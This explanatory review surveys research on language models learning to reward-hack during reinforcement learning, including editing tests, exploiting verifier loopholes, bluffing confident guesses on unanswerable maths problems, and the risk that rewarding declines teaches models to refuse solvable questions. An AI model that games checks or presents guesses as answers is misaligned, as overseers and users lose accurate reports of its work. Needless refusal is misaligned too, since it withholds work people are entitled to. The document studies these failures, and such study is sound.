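Models do not always cheat on tasks that have no honest solution. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. Judges classified 57.1% of all final submissions as cheating, but only 16.3% of those on a classification task with no signal, where honest work should do no better than chance. The kind of shortcut also differed between tasks, so a less tempting or less obvious shortcut could explain the low rate.

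### What training on exploitable tasks does

None of the training experiments described here isolates impossible questions as the cause of cheating. Jose and Stastny (2026) come closest in *Shallow Beliefs*. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with GRPO on 103 programming problems, all with tests they had altered to be wrong. The verifier had loopholes, and the system prompt hinted at them. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, nearly every rollout cheated by the end of training, which lasted only 24 steps. As a control, they closed the loopholes, and the resulting models did not cheat.

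The control shows that the loopholes mattered, but not whether impossibility did. Testing that would require another run with correct tests and the same loopholes and hints, because a model that has just read how to cheat might also learn to cheat on solvable problems. The training pool also consisted entirely of impossible problems, whereas in normal practice other tasks reward honest work.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) shows that models can learn to cheat on tasks that have honest solutions. It uses a number game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file with the problem and another with the test, and can edit both. The training reward depends on whether the test passes. A separate check, hidden from the model, records whether the answer solves the original problem.

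Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight models with reinforcement learning alone. Only two learned to cheat, and the others got better at the game. They then repeated the experiment with a supervised stage before reinforcement learning, training the models to imitate about 15,600 solutions written by o4-mini. All of these solutions passed the test, but about 1.2% did so by cheating. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B then came to cheat in 80% to 90% of rollouts during reinforcement learning, and cheated in over 96% in the final evaluation. Llama-3.1-8B still hardly ever cheated.

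To confirm that the cheating solutions were responsible, Khalifa and colleagues removed them from the supervised data for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Cheating then stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78% of problems honestly, more than with any other remedy they tried.

The teacher, o4-mini, sometimes cheated when it could not find a solution. Of its approximately 16,000 attempts, roughly 400 failed the test and about 190 passed by cheating. If the rounded total is accurate, about a third of the problems that the teacher could not solve honestly still entered the training set as solved. A developer who selects questions near the limit of the teacher's ability would therefore collect a much higher share of cheating solutions than 1.2%, unless something other than the original verifier checks them.

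In a separate experiment, training on sets of 2,000 solutions, of which 5%, 10% or 20% involved cheating, led three smaller models to cheat during reinforcement learning. They started sooner when the share was higher. The cheating also spread to ordinary programming problems. Of the solutions by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that passed the visible tests in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, a monitor judged 3% to be cheating before any of this training and 38% after it.

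Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, used more varied tasks, all with loopholes, including bug fixes, competition problems and rewriting parts of software libraries. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, for 50 steps with 40 tasks per step and eight rollouts per task. They then measured cheating on *ImpossibleBench*, which they had not used in training. On its LiveCodeBench tasks, the cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%, even though the prompt told the model to stop if the tests were flawed. On its SWE-bench tasks, the rate rose only slightly.

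Khursheed and colleagues checked whether any training on code would have this effect by training two other versions of the model on bug fixes with protected tests. Both versions had already been taught a set of rules, including one against gaming evaluations. On the impossible LiveCodeBench tasks, one version cheated 0.5% of the time after the protected training and 52% after training with loopholes. For the other, the rates were 6.4% and 13%. Exploitable tasks seem to be the main cause, although each protected result comes from one run, and the two kinds of training also used different tasks.

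Some direct evidence suggests that harder training tasks make cheating more likely. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on programming problems with a loophole in the verifier. The model learned to cheat in 60% of runs on an easier set of problems and in every run on a harder set. With ten runs per set, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 9% of the time. The result is consistent with the idea that cheating spreads when honest attempts rarely earn reward, but the harder problems were still solvable, so the experiment did not test impossible questions.

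Researchers could test this directly by training one model on tasks with correct tests and another on the same tasks with tests altered to make them impossible, keeping the loopholes and prompts the same. A third run with only a few percent of impossible tasks would show whether the share found in real pools is large enough to matter.

It is also unclear how much learning to cheat affects a model's other behaviour. Jose and Stastny's cheating models scored worse on tests of misaligned conduct, such as framing a colleague in a simulated workplace, but models that never learned to cheat did not. Khursheed and colleagues found serious misalignment in at most 0.5% of answers to general questions after any of their training runs. They also found that harmful actions in simulated workplaces rose only slightly after training with loopholes.

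### How models learn to bluff

In mathematics, a dishonest attempt is usually a confident guess. Suppose the bag question omits the number of blue balls and its answer key is 1/2. Three of eight rollouts assume equal numbers and answer 1/2, three make some other assumption, and two respond that the question cannot be answered. The three that answer 1/2 get an advantage of +1.29, while the other five get −0.77, including the two that correctly identify the question as unanswerable.

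A model can learn to bluff without impossible questions. If half the rollouts solve a sound question, "I don't know" gets the same −1 as a wrong answer. Ordinary training therefore favours guessing, because a guess is sometimes right.

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) measured this effect in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They trained four models on about 40,000 competition problems and told them to answer "I don't know" if they did not know. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. On one set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of the time before training and 8% after. The other models also became less willing to decline, and most ended near zero. No unanswerable questions had been added to this training set, so the drop came from the reward on ordinary ones.

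### Rewarding a model for saying that a task cannot be done

Impossible questions can also teach a model to admit that it doesn't know, if the reward changes. Song and colleagues used o3-mini to rewrite some of the training problems so that they had no answer, for example by deleting a necessary number. The model earned the reward only for saying "I don't know" on these problems and only for the correct answer on the rest. The table compares ordinary training with a run in which the rewritten problems replaced 10% of the training set.

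| Model | Declined unanswerable word problems, ordinary | Same, with 10% unanswerable | Accuracy on AMC 2023, ordinary | Same, with 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 55% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 57% | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 15% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 57% | 47% |

Three of the models learned to decline most unanswerable problems. The smallest did so only when these problems made up 30% of its training set. Accuracy on answerable problems fell by 3 to 10 points on AMC 2023, which has only 40 questions, but hardly changed on MATH-500. Larger shares of unanswerable problems lowered accuracy more. When they made up half the training set, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy fell from about 55% to 45%.

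The habit of declining carried over to unanswerable factual questions, which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 99% of the time. That figure is hard to interpret because the answerable test questions were all in mathematics. A model that had started to decline factual questions in general would get the same score.

OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5 says the developers similarly gave the model tasks it could not complete and rewarded it for admitting this. GPT-5 still cheated on more than half of the SWE-bench tasks in *ImpossibleBench*, but it cheated much less often when the prompt gave it a fixed way to report a faulty task. The training may have made it more likely to admit failure when it had a clear way to do so.

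This use of impossible questions needs a separate reward, because the usual tests and answer keys give no credit to a model that reports that the tests contradict the task or answers "I don't know". The reward also has to depend on a label for whether the question is answerable. Failed attempts alone are not enough to assign that label, because rewarding a model for declining every question it has failed would teach it to give up on problems it could learn to solve.

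Developers therefore usually make impossible questions by altering sound ones, but the alterations also need checking. Song and colleagues reviewed a sample of the problems o3-mini had rewritten and accepted only 87% as properly unanswerable. Zhong and colleagues checked their altered SWE-bench tasks by confirming that both the original fix and an empty one failed. A test file that does not run passes this check, because every fix fails it. Khursheed and colleagues later dropped 120 of the 696 altered SWE-bench tasks because their test files were broken.

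Even perfect labels can lead to too much refusal. Suppose a share u of the questions is unanswerable and the policy cannot tell which ones they are. Declining then earns an average reward of u. Attempting an answer earns (1 − u)p, where p is the pass rate on answerable questions of that kind. Declining pays better whenever

p < u / (1 − u)

With 10% unanswerable questions, this threshold is 11%. With 30% it is 43%, and with 50% it is 100%, so the policy would do best to decline everything. Real models can often detect that a number is missing, which makes the problem less severe. But on the hardest questions, a model's pass rate is lowest relative to the threshold, and a missing condition is also hardest to detect. A policy that declines every question with a low pass rate would stop producing the rare successes that GRPO learns from.

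A smaller reward for declining would reduce this risk. If declining correctly earned 0.2 instead of 1, the threshold with 10% unanswerable questions would fall from 11% to about 2%. A policy that recognizes an impossible question would still get more reward by declining, because a wrong guess earns nothing. Training could also reward a refusal only if it identifies the missing or contradictory condition, which would distinguish recognizing that a question has no answer from being unable to solve it. Song and colleagues did not test either change.

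The impossible items probably also have to resemble the tasks on which developers want honesty. Khursheed and colleagues added conversations about following rules to training that contained loopholes, and some of these conversations rewarded the model for not gaming a measure. The conversations made up about a quarter of the text the model generated in training, but it cheated on *ImpossibleBench* just as much as it did without them.
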